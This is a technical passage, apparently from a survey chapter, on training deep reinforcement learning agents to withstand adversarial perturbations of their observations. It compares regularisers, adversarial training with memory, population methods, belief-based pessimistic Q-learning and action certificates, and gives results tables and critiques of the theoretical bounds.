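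All three penalties contain a maximum over observations, which the algorithm must estimate for every recorded state. One method is a gradient search, with noise added for the same reason as in the maximal action difference attack. The search can miss the worst observation and so underestimate the penalty.

The alternative, *convex relaxation*, computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move by replacing each nonlinear unit with simple bounds and carrying them from layer to layer. Minimising this upper limit also limits the true maximum, but the limit can be loose. For example, a network might have two hidden units that both copy its input, and output their difference, which is always zero. If the input can vary by 0.1 either way, the simplest version of the method, interval arithmetic, gives each unit a range of ±0.1 and the output a range of ±0.2, because it ignores the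 fact that the two units move together. More refined relaxations avoid this mistake but require more computation. Relaxation also yields certificates for individual actions.

### Results in 2020

The table shows average rewards without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The "attacked in training" agents received false observations at half of their training steps, chosen to make the agent's own value estimate low. Humanoid is a simulated walking figure with 376 observed coordinates.

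| Robot | Standard PPO | PPO, attacked in training | SA-PPO, noisy search | SA-PPO, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Attacking the agent during training made it perform very poorly, probably in part because an untrained agent that falls over at every attempt gathers little useful experience. The regulariser avoids this problem because the agent still collects its experience from true observations.

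SA-PPO raised Humanoid's reward under attack from 884 to 6,074, and its natural reward rose too. Zhang and colleagues saw similar gains with DDPG on the four-legged Ant, where the natural reward rose from 1,487 to 2,186 and the reward under attack from 142 to 2,007. They also trained at least 15 agents with each of PPO and SA-PPO, and the typical SA-PPO agent was clearly more robust.

Neither way of estimating the maximum was always better. The noisy search did better under attack on all three robots in the table. On the Atari game RoadRunner, the reward under attack was 20,402 after training with a gradient search and 44,732 after training with relaxation. On Freeway, relaxation raised the reward under attack from 23.7 to 30.0 but lowered the reward without an attack from 33.9 to 30.0.

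These figures are now mainly of historical interest because none of the five attacks used a learned adversary. In *A Unified and Constrained View*, a Walker2d agent trained with the same penalty scored 6,129 without an attack but only 401 under the strongest of 2,328 attackers.

### Weighting changes by what they cost

SA-DQN tries to keep the preferred action in first place even when the runner-up is just as good. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, changed this. Their method, RADIAL-RL, uses interval arithmetic to find a lower limit $\underline Q$ and an upper limit $\overline Q$ for the estimated return of each action over all permitted observations. For the action taken, $a$, and each alternative $y$, let $q = \max(0, Q(s,a)-Q(s,y))$ be what the agent would lose by switching. The penalty is

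$$\sum_y q\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 q\big).$$

Suppose that the chosen action is worth 10, one alternative 9.9 and another 4, and that perturbations can move each estimate by 2. The range of the alternative worth 9.9 overlaps heavily with that of the chosen action, but this alternative contributes only $0.1\times 3.95 \approx 0.4$. The alternative worth 4 can reach at most 6, while the chosen action never falls below 8, so their ranges do not overlap. It still contributes $6\times 1 = 6$, because the method requires a margin of half the difference in value, which is 3, and the gap between the ranges is only 2.

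For PPO, RADIAL-RL computes the usual loss with pessimistic action probabilities. If an action turned out better than average, it uses the lowest probability that any permitted observation could produce for that action. If the action turned out worse than average, it uses the highest.

The agents learned with perturbations of 1/255 per pixel and often withstood larger ones. On RoadRunner with perturbations of 5/255, the SA-DQN agent scored 3,350 and the RADIAL agent 23,820. Training the RADIAL agent took 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested agents on game levels not seen in training. In Fruitbot, perturbations of 5/255 reduced a standard PPO agent's score from 26.1 to 8.5 and the RADIAL agent's from 26.1 to 25.8.

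The robot results are less convincing because maximal action difference was the only attack tested. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.075, the standard agent scored higher under this attack (5,179) than the RADIAL agent (4,480) or SA-PPO (4,179). The hardened agents did better only at a budget of 0.15, where they stayed at 4,000 or above while the standard agent dropped to 1,484.

In 2022, Liang and colleagues went further with *worst-case-aware* training, or WocaR-RL. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the method trains a second critic, without collecting any attacked runs, to estimate each action's return if the adversary keeps attacking afterwards. The policy then learns to favour actions whose ordinary and worst-case returns are both high.

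The vehicle in the last section's example can be one or two metres from the wall. At two metres, an ordinary critic assigns a higher value to moving closer than to holding position. But under the worst attack, the state values are 0 at one metre and 1 at two, so moving closer is worth 1 and holding is worth $0.5 + 0.9\times 1 = 1.4$. The worst-case critic therefore assigns the higher value to staying away from the wall, information that a penalty on changes in the action does not provide.

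### One bound for three methods, and robustness as a constraint

By 2026, researchers had repeatedly found that adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR made agents more robust. *A Unified and Constrained View* offers an explanation. Let $A_\pi(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, and let $\pi_\nu$ be the policy under its worst adversary. Then

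$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\le -\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb E_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\nu}[A_\pi(s,a)]+\frac{2\beta\max|A_\pi|}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\mathbb E_s\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_\nu)\big],$$

with both averages over the states of ordinary runs. The first term is RADIAL's objective up to a constant factor, if one ignores a clipping step in PPO. It measures how bad the induced actions are. The second term is the SA penalty, and it accounts for the attack leading the agent into different states. A similar bound contains the WocaR objective and twice the corrected SA term.

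These bounds support using the penalties together. They give little information about the size of the loss, because at $\beta = 0.99$ the second term still multiplies the distance by 19,800 times the largest advantage.

The paper also adjusts the penalty's weight during training, whereas designers usually try several fixed weights and keep the best. Its new methods set a limit on the return lost under attack, for instance 20 percent of the current return. They estimate this loss from the bounds above, raise the weight while the estimate exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.

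The table gives the reward without an attack and under the strongest of the 2,328 attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL and SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR and SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
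| Limit on loss, SA bound | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Limit on loss, RADIAL bound | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

Adding the SA penalty helped RADIAL and WocaR on every robot. The best result on each robot came from one of the two methods with a limit, but neither method was best on all the robots. Each figure is for one selected agent, and rewards varied a lot between episodes. On Walker2d, the standard deviation under attack was often above 1,000.

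Training does not seem to enforce the limit. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the Hopper agent in the last row still lost 43 percent of its reward, although the comparison is rough because the tolerance refers to discounted returns. The reason may be that the bound is so pessimistic. At $\beta = 0.99$, the SA version can guarantee a loss of at most 20 percent only if the average distance is below about 0.001, which is equivalent to a shift of one four-hundredth of a standard deviation in a single Gaussian action. A useful policy can hardly be that insensitive, so the weight probably keeps rising for much of the training. The tolerance is then effectively another setting to tune. Consistent with this, a stricter tolerance did not reliably help. On HalfCheetah, the RADIAL version earned only 888 under the Robust Sarsa attack with a tolerance of 10 percent, compared with 4,680 at 20 percent.

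### Removing weights from the network

A network with fewer connections has fewer ways to amplify a disturbance. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, turned this idea into a theorem about *pruning*, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They bound the sensitivity of the whole network by a product $\tilde L$ of one number per layer, each computed from the sizes of that layer's weights. Combined with the 2020 bound, this gives

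$$\max_s\,[V_\pi(s)-\underline V_\pi(s)]\le \alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ depends on the randomness of the actions. Setting a weight to zero can never increase $\tilde L$, so pruning never makes the guarantee worse.

The title claims more than the theorem, which concerns only an upper bound on sensitivity. The actual sensitivity can rise while the bound falls. In the network whose two hidden units cancel, the output never reacts to the input. If pruning removes one of the two output connections, the output follows the input exactly, yet the bound $\tilde L$ falls from 2 to 1.41.

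The bound is also very loose. With the paper's action noise of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a Euclidean budget of 0.075, it is informative for non-negative rewards only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.017. A policy with $\tilde L$ that small would hardly change its mean action in response to its observations.

A further theorem bounds the pruned agent's shortfall under attack by the sum of the original agent's shortfall without an attack, a term for the performance that pruning destroys, and the sensitivity term above. Pruning raises the second term and lowers the third, so a moderate amount should work best.

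Pedley and colleagues tested this on three robots, mostly with agents that also had the SA penalty. They looked for the "sweet spot", the share of removed weights with the best average of natural and attack performance. When they removed the smallest weights, the results relative to the unpruned agent were:

| Robot | Weights removed | Natural reward | Reward under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
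| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 |

These figures are averages over five training runs, and choosing the best pruning level after seeing the results inflates them somewhat. The paper says that the gains persist across runs, but its appendix shows that in seven of twelve combinations of robot and pruning method, the worst run did worse under attack than the unpruned baseline. On Walker2d, one method's worst run scored 22 percent of the baseline. None of the reported attacks used a learned adversary. Pruning looks like an easy addition to other defences, provided that the designer retests the pruned agent.

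### Smooth policies with bad plans

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues pointed out the limits of their own regulariser. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO earned a reward of 3,632 without an attack, about half of standard PPO's 7,117. It did far better under attack (3,028 against −660), but a designer who thinks attacks are rare may not want to give up that much reward. Increasing the penalty's weight did not fix this. On Hopper, the largest weight cut the reward without an attack to 1,436, and no weight did as well under attack as training against a learned adversary.

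An agent can be vulnerable to corrupted observations because its network is fragile or because its policy is intrinsically weak. The regulariser addresses the first problem by training the network to change its output little when the observation changes slightly. It does not train the agent to choose a safer route.

For example, a vehicle might try to stay one metre from a wall while every distance reading is a metre too high. At each step it corrects a fixed fraction of the error it sees. Reducing that fraction makes the policy smoother, so the false reading changes each action very little. But each of those changes moves the vehicle toward the wall, so it still drifts there, only more slowly. Changing the target to two metres would keep the vehicle one metre away without making the policy any smoother.

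The effect on natural reward seems to depend a good deal on the method. On Humanoid the penalty raised the natural reward, and on HalfCheetah the 2026 agent with a limit based on the SA bound earned 4,983 without an attack and 4,802 under the strongest one. Smoothness alone does less to answer the objection about bad plans. WocaR addresses that objection by estimating future losses. Zhang and colleagues instead combined the regulariser with a learned adversary and a memory, and their agent earned 6,157 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 4,806 under the strongest one.

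### Robust to noise, fragile to brightness

A different criticism concerns changes that no attacker designed. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) brightened, darkened, blurred or slightly rotated the screens of Atari games, or shifted them by a pixel or two. These changes did not depend on the agent's network or the current situation, but they severely reduced the performance of standard agents. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees reduced a standard agent's score by 99.7 percent.

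Korkmaz then compared standard agents with agents hardened by SA-DQN and RADIAL. When the brightness rose by between 3.1 and 20 grey levels, the hardened agent's performance collapsed, while the standard agent's barely changed. The hardened agents also did worse over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Korkmaz concludes that this kind of training makes agents less robust overall. The proposed explanation is that adversarial noise consists mainly of fine detail, so agents that learn to ignore it become more sensitive to coarse changes such as brightness.

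The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. In a comparison on BankHeist and Pong at fixed perturbation strengths, standard and hardened agents both lost at least 80 percent of their score in nearly every test, so the results give little basis for ranking them. The one clear exception favours hardening, since the SA-DQN agent lost 0.3 percent of its score when the BankHeist screen was blurred and the standard agent lost 98 percent. The brightness result is still a serious concern, because a camera's exposure drifts far more often than someone tampers with its pixels.

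This does not contradict the theory, however, because a rise of 3.1 grey levels is already about three times the budget of 1/255 that SA-DQN and RADIAL used in training. Before Korkmaz's paper, Oikarinen and colleagues had acknowledged that their method covers only perturbations of bounded size, and warned that terms such as "certified defense" could mislead non-experts. They suggested extending the method to rotations and changes of brightness or colour.

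An SA-MDP can let the adversary change the brightness of an image. This is an easy case because a uniform shift of up to 20 grey levels either way has only 41 whole-number settings, and training could check them all. Combining brightness with blur, rotation and translation multiplies the number of cases, and the agent may still fail under a change that the designer did not think to include.

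## Training against a learned adversary, with memory

An agent is more likely to learn a safer route if, during training, it loses reward to attacks on the risky one. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues therefore added their learned adversary to training and called the method *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA). Earlier methods that attacked agents during training had mostly used gradient attacks guided by a critic, which were too weak to prepare an agent for stronger attacks.

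### Freezing one player at a time

The agent and the adversary are separate neural networks, and PPO trains both. One round has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent. Let the adversary perturb its observations for a batch of steps, and record the true states, the perturbations and the negative of the agent's rewards.
2. Update the adversary on this record, so that it does more damage.
3. Freeze the adversary. Let the agent act on the false observations, and record what it saw, did and earned.
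4. Update the agent on this record, so that it earns more.

Zhang and colleagues made one update per player in each round, so neither finished adapting to the other. They also found that the agent has to learn from the false observations throughout, because training its policy and value estimates on the true states gave worse results.

Pinto and colleagues had used the same alternation in 2017 with an adversary that applies forces.

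### Why the agent's half needs memory

An agent faces an ordinary MDP against a frozen pushing adversary, but a POMDP against a frozen observation adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove the second point by constructing a POMDP that gives the agent exactly the same experience. The best policy in a POMDP usually needs memory, so a memoryless agent may be unable to play the best response even after perfect training.

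A gridworld from Zhang and colleagues shows how much memory can matter. An adversary that introduces one-cell errors in the observed position drives an otherwise perfect memoryless policy into traps. Zhang and colleagues froze this adversary and gave the resulting POMDP to SARSOP, an approximate planner, which returned a controller with eight internal states. Each internal state prescribes a move, and the next observation determines which internal state follows. The controller earned close to the perfect reward under the same attack.

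That result holds against one frozen adversary, and an adversary trained against the controller might find new false observations that work. Planners of this kind also cannot handle problems as large as controlling a simulated robot. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps.

### What the 2021 experiments separate

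The table gives rewards under the strongest of six kinds of attack. These attacks included hundreds of separately trained adversaries. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. "Penalty" is the regulariser from the previous section.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
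| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| PPO with penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone helps little, because an agent that has never met false observations has no reason to learn to check observations against the past. Training against the adversary helps on every robot, and adding memory helps further on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. On HalfCheetah the gain from memory is 315, but rewards varied so much between episodes that the standard error of this difference is about 360.

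The penalty matters most on Ant, which has 111 observed coordinates. Adding it to ATLA with memory raises the reward from 716 to 3,765, and an agent trained with the penalty but no adversary or memory still reaches 2,511. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing bad plans, which the adversary exposes, from a fragile network, which the penalty repairs. The ablation supports that explanation, but it didn't include an agent with memory and the penalty but no adversary, so we can't tell how much of the increase from 2,511 to 3,765 came from the adversary and how much from memory.

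These results are out of date. The later PA-AD attack reduced the score of the best HalfCheetah agent in the table to 2,576 and did even more damage on Ant.

### How alternation goes wrong

The three-state example from the section on SA-MDPs shows the basic problem. Moving is right in $S_1$, staying is right in the other two states, and the adversary may show any state. Let each player switch to a best memoryless reply in turn:

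1. The agent moves on seeing "$S_1$" and stays otherwise.
2. The adversary shows $S_1$ as "$S_2$" and the other states as "$S_1$". The agent earns 0.
3. The agent learns to move on "$S_2$" and stay on "$S_1$". It earns 100.
4. The adversary shows $S_1$ truthfully and the other states as "$S_2$". The agent earns 0.
5. The agent learns to move on "$S_1$" and stay on "$S_2$", which is where it started. It earns 100.

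The agent's return alternates between 0 and 100 for as long as training continues. A designer who stopped after step 3 or 5 and tested against the current adversary would see a perfect score.

Smaller updates reduce the oscillations but do not remove their cause. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), training becomes unstable if the adversary changes too fast. If the agent trains too long against one adversary, it overfits to that adversary, forgets how to handle earlier ones and starts to oscillate.

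An agent can also overfit to the kind of adversary it trains against. Sun and colleagues repeated ATLA with PA-AD as the training opponent. On Ant, their agent earned 3,694 under an ordinary learned adversary, slightly less than the original ATLA agent, but it earned 2,986 under PA-AD, compared with 220 for the original. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a similar result in Go, although the adversary there plays legal moves and doesn't falsify observations. Further training made the program KataGo immune to a particular adversary, but after a little fine-tuning the adversary could win again.

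The opposite failure is excess caution. In a gridworld example from Schott and colleagues, where the attacks are on the dynamics, an agent that plans for the worst case never takes the path to the goal. A strong adversary can also stop the agent from learning anything early in training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* therefore reimplements ATLA so that the attack budget rises gradually while the agent trains, though the adversary always trains at full budget. It describes this schedule, which the original lacked, as important for convergence.

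*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that alternation also doubles the number of training steps, and that earlier alternating methods worked only with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which cannot reuse old experience.

### Training against a population

One way to stop the cycling is to keep every past opponent. Liang, Sun and colleagues adapted a method called *policy space response oracles* to do this in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023). The method stores a population of agents and a population of adversaries, measures how each agent does against each adversary, and computes an equilibrium of the game defined by those results. Each side then trains a new policy against the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to its own population.

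In the three-state example with equally likely starts, the cycle above produces two agents and two adversaries:

| Agent | Against the adversary of step 2 | Against the adversary of step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on "$S_1$" | 0 | 100 |
| Moves on "$S_2$" | 100 | 0 |
| Always stays (added next) | 66.7 | 66.7 |

With only the first two agents, both sides should mix half and half, which gives a value of 50. Against the adversary's mixture, the best deterministic memoryless agent always stays and earns 66.7. Once this agent joins the population, neither side can improve by adding another deterministic memoryless rule, so the method stops.

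Liang and colleagues prove that their version, GRAD, reaches an approximate equilibrium when the horizon is finite and the actions are discrete. In every round that falls short of one, at least one side adds a policy it didn't have, and there are only finitely many to add. This argument also needs finitely many observations and nearly perfect training in each round, so it doesn't cover the robots in their experiments. The number of rounds can also be enormous. With ten observations and four actions there are already about a million memoryless policies. (Kaplowitz and colleagues compute equilibria with error bounds, but only for much smaller games.)

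GRAD targets adversaries whose perturbation $p_t$ can change only slowly:

$$\lVert p_t\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

Liang and colleagues usually set $\bar\varepsilon$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$. Errors that steadily push the readings in one direction can unbalance a robot more than errors that alternate between left and right. Under such attacks, GRAD's reward was on average 45 percent higher than the strongest baseline's. Under a variant of the attack that ties each perturbation to the average of the last ten, GRAD's reward on Humanoid was 2,736, compared with 2,017 for WocaR and 1,573 for ATLA with PA-AD. On HalfCheetah its lead over WocaR was small, 4,439 to 4,228.

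The comparison is not quite fair, since GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the ATLA baselines for 2 or 10 million. Liang and colleagues also found that attacks on the WocaR agent became *weaker* when they loosened the limit $\bar\varepsilon$. A looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one permits, so a perfectly trained adversary could not do worse under the looser one. The result suggests that coupling made good attacks easier to find, and that the unrestricted adversaries used in most evaluations had not found the strongest attacks available to them.

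### Choosing among policies during operation

Preparing for the worst attack lowers an agent's reward when the attack is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains a small set of policies and lets the agent shift towards whichever earns the most reward against the attacker it faces.

The set should contain no useless policies. Suppose a cautious policy earns 60 without an attack and 50 under a strong one, and a bold policy earns 100 and 10. A third policy that earns 70 and 20 is useless, because flipping a coin between the first two earns 80 and 30 on average. Liu and colleagues call such a policy *dominated*. To find a new policy that is not dominated, they train an agent and an attacker together, and reward the attacker for hurting the existing policies while sparing the new one. This trains the attacker to find situations that the existing policies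 handle badly.

During operation, a bandit algorithm draws one policy per episode and gives more weight to those that have earned more. With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, its average shortfall against the best policy in the set is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies, this is 20 percent of the maximum return after 800 episodes and falls to 2 percent after 80,000. In the experiments the agent settled on its best policy within 800 episodes, which is fast in a simulator but slow on a ship. The agent must also observe its true reward during operation, which the agents in the illusory-attack experiments could not do.

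With five policies, the method scored 5,769 on Ant without an attack and 4,312 under PA-AD. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,095 and 4,411. All four scores are higher than those of ATLA, its PA-AD version and WocaR, but training took roughly twice as long as for the latter two. Three policies were enough to beat these baselines under PA-AD. But small sets are not always enough. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4 against some attacker. For 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million.

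### Keeping a list of possible states

A recurrent network has to discover by trial and error how the past constrains the present. An agent that knows the dynamics and the budget can compute it. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the agent a *belief* $M_t$, here meaning the set of states that fit everything it has seen and done. After action $a_t$ and observation $\hat s_{t+1}$, the agent moves every member of the set forward and discards those too far from the new observation:

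$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s' \mid s,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s\in M_t\}\ \cap\ B(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

For the vehicle beside the wall, this is the calculation that narrowed its position to between 7.5 and 8 metres. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case over the set,

$$\arg\max_a \min_{m\in M_t} Q(m,a),$$

where $Q(m,a)$ is the learned return of action $a$ in true state $m$. Training uses the same worst-case choice inside the learning target, the quantity towards which each update moves $Q$.

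That second use causes trouble in theory. The worst-case choice depends on the current $Q$, so the update is generally not a contraction and $Q$ may never settle. Sun and Zheng bound the loss anyway, for a simplified version without history. If rewards and transition probabilities change at limited rates $l_r$ and $l_p$ between nearby states, the eventual gap to the best return without an attack is at most

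$$\frac{1+\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\cdot 2\varepsilon\beta\left(l_r + l_p\,|S|\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\beta}\right),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. At $\beta = 0.99$ the leading fraction is 19,900. The bound says almost nothing about a problem of realistic size, and nothing at all when the states are continuous and $l_p$ is not zero.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a continuous gridworld with a large attack budget, the full method earned 176 under a gradient attack, compared with −71 for taking the worst case over the whole ball around the observation and 46 for acting greedily on a single estimated state. On Atari, where listing the possible screens is infeasible, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model to turn each perturbed screen into a few plausible clean ones. In Pong with a budget of 15/255, that agent scored 19.3 under PA-AD, while the SA-DQN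 agent scored −20. Cleaning the screen without pessimism scored 18.8, so nearly all the protection in Pong came from the cleaning.

### Pessimistic behaviour with an ordinary learning target

Every decision under the belief method requires an update of the set and a search through it. If the robustness were already in the learned $Q$, the agent could drop both after training. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this with a method called PB-GT, for pessimistic behaviour and greedy target. It starts from an ordinary Q-learning agent and continues as follows:

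1. In the true state $s$, the attacker shows the permitted observation that leads to the action with the lowest $Q$ in $s$.
2. The agent updates its belief and takes the action with the best worst case, or occasionally a random one.
3. The learner, which sees the true states during training, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $R + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
4. After training, the agent discards the belief and takes the action with the highest $Q$ at whatever state it observes.

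Only step 3 differs from the training of Sun and Zheng, whose target takes the worst case over the belief at the next step.

The ordinary target restores convergence. With a discount factor below 1 and enough visits to every state and action, $Q$ converges to the optimal values of the MDP *without an adversary*, because training under attack changes which states the agent visits but not the values it is trying to learn. This guarantee does not cover performance under attack. If anything, it is a reason to expect PB-GT to fail, because ordinary Q-learning converges to the same values, and an agent that acts greedily on them can be fooled in the same ways.

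The method assumes that the learner sees true states and rewards during training and knows the budget or an upper bound on it. In these experiments, the belief also relies on known dynamics.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested each learned $Q$ with both ways of choosing actions. The small grid has 5 × 5 cells, and the agent loses 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps. Its worst score is the lowest it gets against 21 learned attackers or with no attack, averaged over 500 training runs. The continuous grid results come from five runs.

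| Learned $Q$ | Choice of action | Small grid, no attack | Small grid, worst score | Continuous grid, no attack | Continuous grid, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic target | Worst case | −687 | −744 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Pessimistic target | Greedy | −15 | −976 | 4.4 | −15.4 |
| PB-GT | Worst case | −732 | −848 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.5 | −950 | 4.6 | −17.0 |

On the continuous grid, nearly all the protection comes from how the agent chooses actions after training, and the pessimistic target adds nothing measurable. The pessimistic target helps on the small grid. When both agents used the worst-case choice there, the agent trained with the pessimistic target had the better worst score in 65 percent of runs. PB-GT as designed (last row) does about as well as ordinary Q-learning, which scored −969 in the worst case on the small grid.

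The most striking result is on CartPole, where Venkatesh and colleagues took agents that had never trained under attack and changed only how they chose actions. Choosing greedily, the agents scored about 290 under random noise and about 300 under a search attack. With the worst-case choice, they kept the perfect score of 500 under both. This took 34 times as much computation per decision, but still only about a millisecond. But in a smaller test with attacks on the pole's sensors, doubling the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the worst average score from 500 to 140.

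On the small grid, caution often kept the agent from reaching the goal. Even without an attack, the set of possible positions contained between three and four cells on average, often including some next to a bomb. About 70 percent of the runs with the pessimistic $Q$ hit the 1,000-step limit. With the same $Q$, an agent that acted greedily on its true position typically reached the goal. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the worst-case choice only when the set is large or the best two actions are nearly tied, but they haven't tested this.

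### How beliefs relate to the worst consistent state

These defences are close to Bernhard's minimax controller. When errors have a hard limit, the belief is the set of states with a finite cost-to-come. An observation adversary can't change the transitions, so the full-information value is the optimal value without an attack, which PB-GT learns. (Bernhard also takes the worst case over random transitions, whereas $Q$ averages over them.) The nearest counterpart of his controller is therefore the third row of the table, which combines PB-GT's $Q$ with the worst-case choice of action.

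That choice, which Bernhard's theorem also gives, is safer than acting on the single worst state. In the earlier example with a hidden state of −1 or +1, it guarantees a cost of 1, while acting on +1 can lead to a cost of 4.

The belief methods no longer have a proof that the resulting policy is optimal. Bernhard's proof requires the gap between choosing with and without knowledge of the state to be a constant known in advance. Nobody has checked this condition for the learned agents, and the usual argument for it relies on convexity in the control, so it doesn't apply when the agent has four discrete moves.

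The belief also leaves out part of the cost-to-come, namely the reward the agent may have lost on the way to each possible state. This does no harm on the small grid, because every step before the end gives the same reward in every state.

A more serious problem there is that $Q$ is computed as if the agent will see its true state from the next step on. Suppose that heading for the goal would hit the bomb from one of the possible cells, for a reward of −10, while stepping aside gives −1 and then at least 4 if the agent can see its state. Stepping aside looks better, with a worst case of 3 against −10. But the next reading leaves the agent just as unsure, so it steps aside again, and may keep doing so until time runs out. The exact recursion of James and Baras avoids this problem because it values the future using only the information the controller will have.

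The pessimistic target builds some of the later uncertainty into $Q$, but $Q$ still assigns its values to single states. Baras and Patel proved that no function of single states other than the full-information value can make the method optimal in general. A more pessimistic function can still guarantee a bound on the cost if it passes their one-step test, but no one has applied that test to these agents.

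If the agent computes the belief exactly and the attacker stays within the budget, the true state is always in the belief set. Venkatesh and colleagues preserve this guarantee on the continuous grid and CartPole with boxes computed from the known dynamics. Sun and Zheng's agent for continuous states instead uses a recurrent network, trained on random actions and random attacks, to propose a handful of likely states. A deliberate attacker may produce histories very different from the training data, and the agent may then take the worst case over a set of proposed states that leaves out the true one.

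## Establishing what is guaranteed

A claim that an agent is robust may rest on a bound that covers every trajectory, on a certificate for its actions or its return, or only on attacks that failed. The claim can be wrong for a different reason in each case, so anyone judging it needs to know which kind of support it has.

An H-infinity gain bound holds on every trajectory that starts from rest, however much the adversary knows and however it adapts. For the one-state vehicle, the controller designed at $\gamma = 2$ keeps the output energy below four times the disturbance energy. But the proof assumes the model $\dot x = u + w$. If the real steering is delayed by more than about 1.75 time units, the loop formed by the vehicle, the estimator $\dot{\hat x} = -2.598\,\hat x + 1.732\,y$ and the control $u = -1.155\,\hat x$ becomes unstable, and no finite $\gamma$ bounds the gain.

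Neural agents usually act in systems that nobody can solve this way. An attack on such an agent gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return, and a return certificate gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are far apart, either the attack was weak or the certificate is loose, and it is often hard to tell which.

### Certificates for single actions

For an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated return $Q$, let $a^*$ be its choice in the true state $s$. Convex relaxation gives, for every other action $a$, a number $u_a(s)$ with

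$$Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*) \le u_a(s)\quad\text{for all } \hat s\in B(s).$$

If every $u_a(s)$ is negative, no permitted observation can change the action.

If this holds at every step of an unattacked run, an attack cannot change the return, given the same start and the same chance events. The first true state is the same, so the agent takes the same action, earns the same reward and reaches the same next state. The same argument applies at each later step. It is enough to check the states of the unattacked run, because the attacked run visits no others.

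Zhang and colleagues reported the share of certified actions for SA-DQN, trained with convex relaxation, at a budget of 1/255 per pixel:

| Game | Actions certified | Score, no attack | Score, ten-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 1.000 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 0.984 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 0.475 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

A rate of 0.984 does not guarantee 98.4 percent of the score. With $n$ uncertified states and $m$ possible actions in each, finding the worst return may take up to $m^n$ runs. (The paper prints $n^m$.) If a run has 1,000 decisions and each uncertified state has two possible actions, BankHeist's rate would leave 16 uncertified states and up to 65,536 runs to try. RoadRunner's would leave 525 states and up to about $10^{158}$ runs. These counts are too low, since a changed action leads to new states that may also be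 uncertified.

An agent can have a low certified rate and still withstand attacks. The RoadRunner agent's score did not fall under attack, although fewer than half of its actions had a certificate. When Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with a gradient search instead of the relaxation, the certified rate was zero on all four games, yet the agent still won every point at Pong under attack. The relaxation may be too loose to certify a network that was not trained with it.

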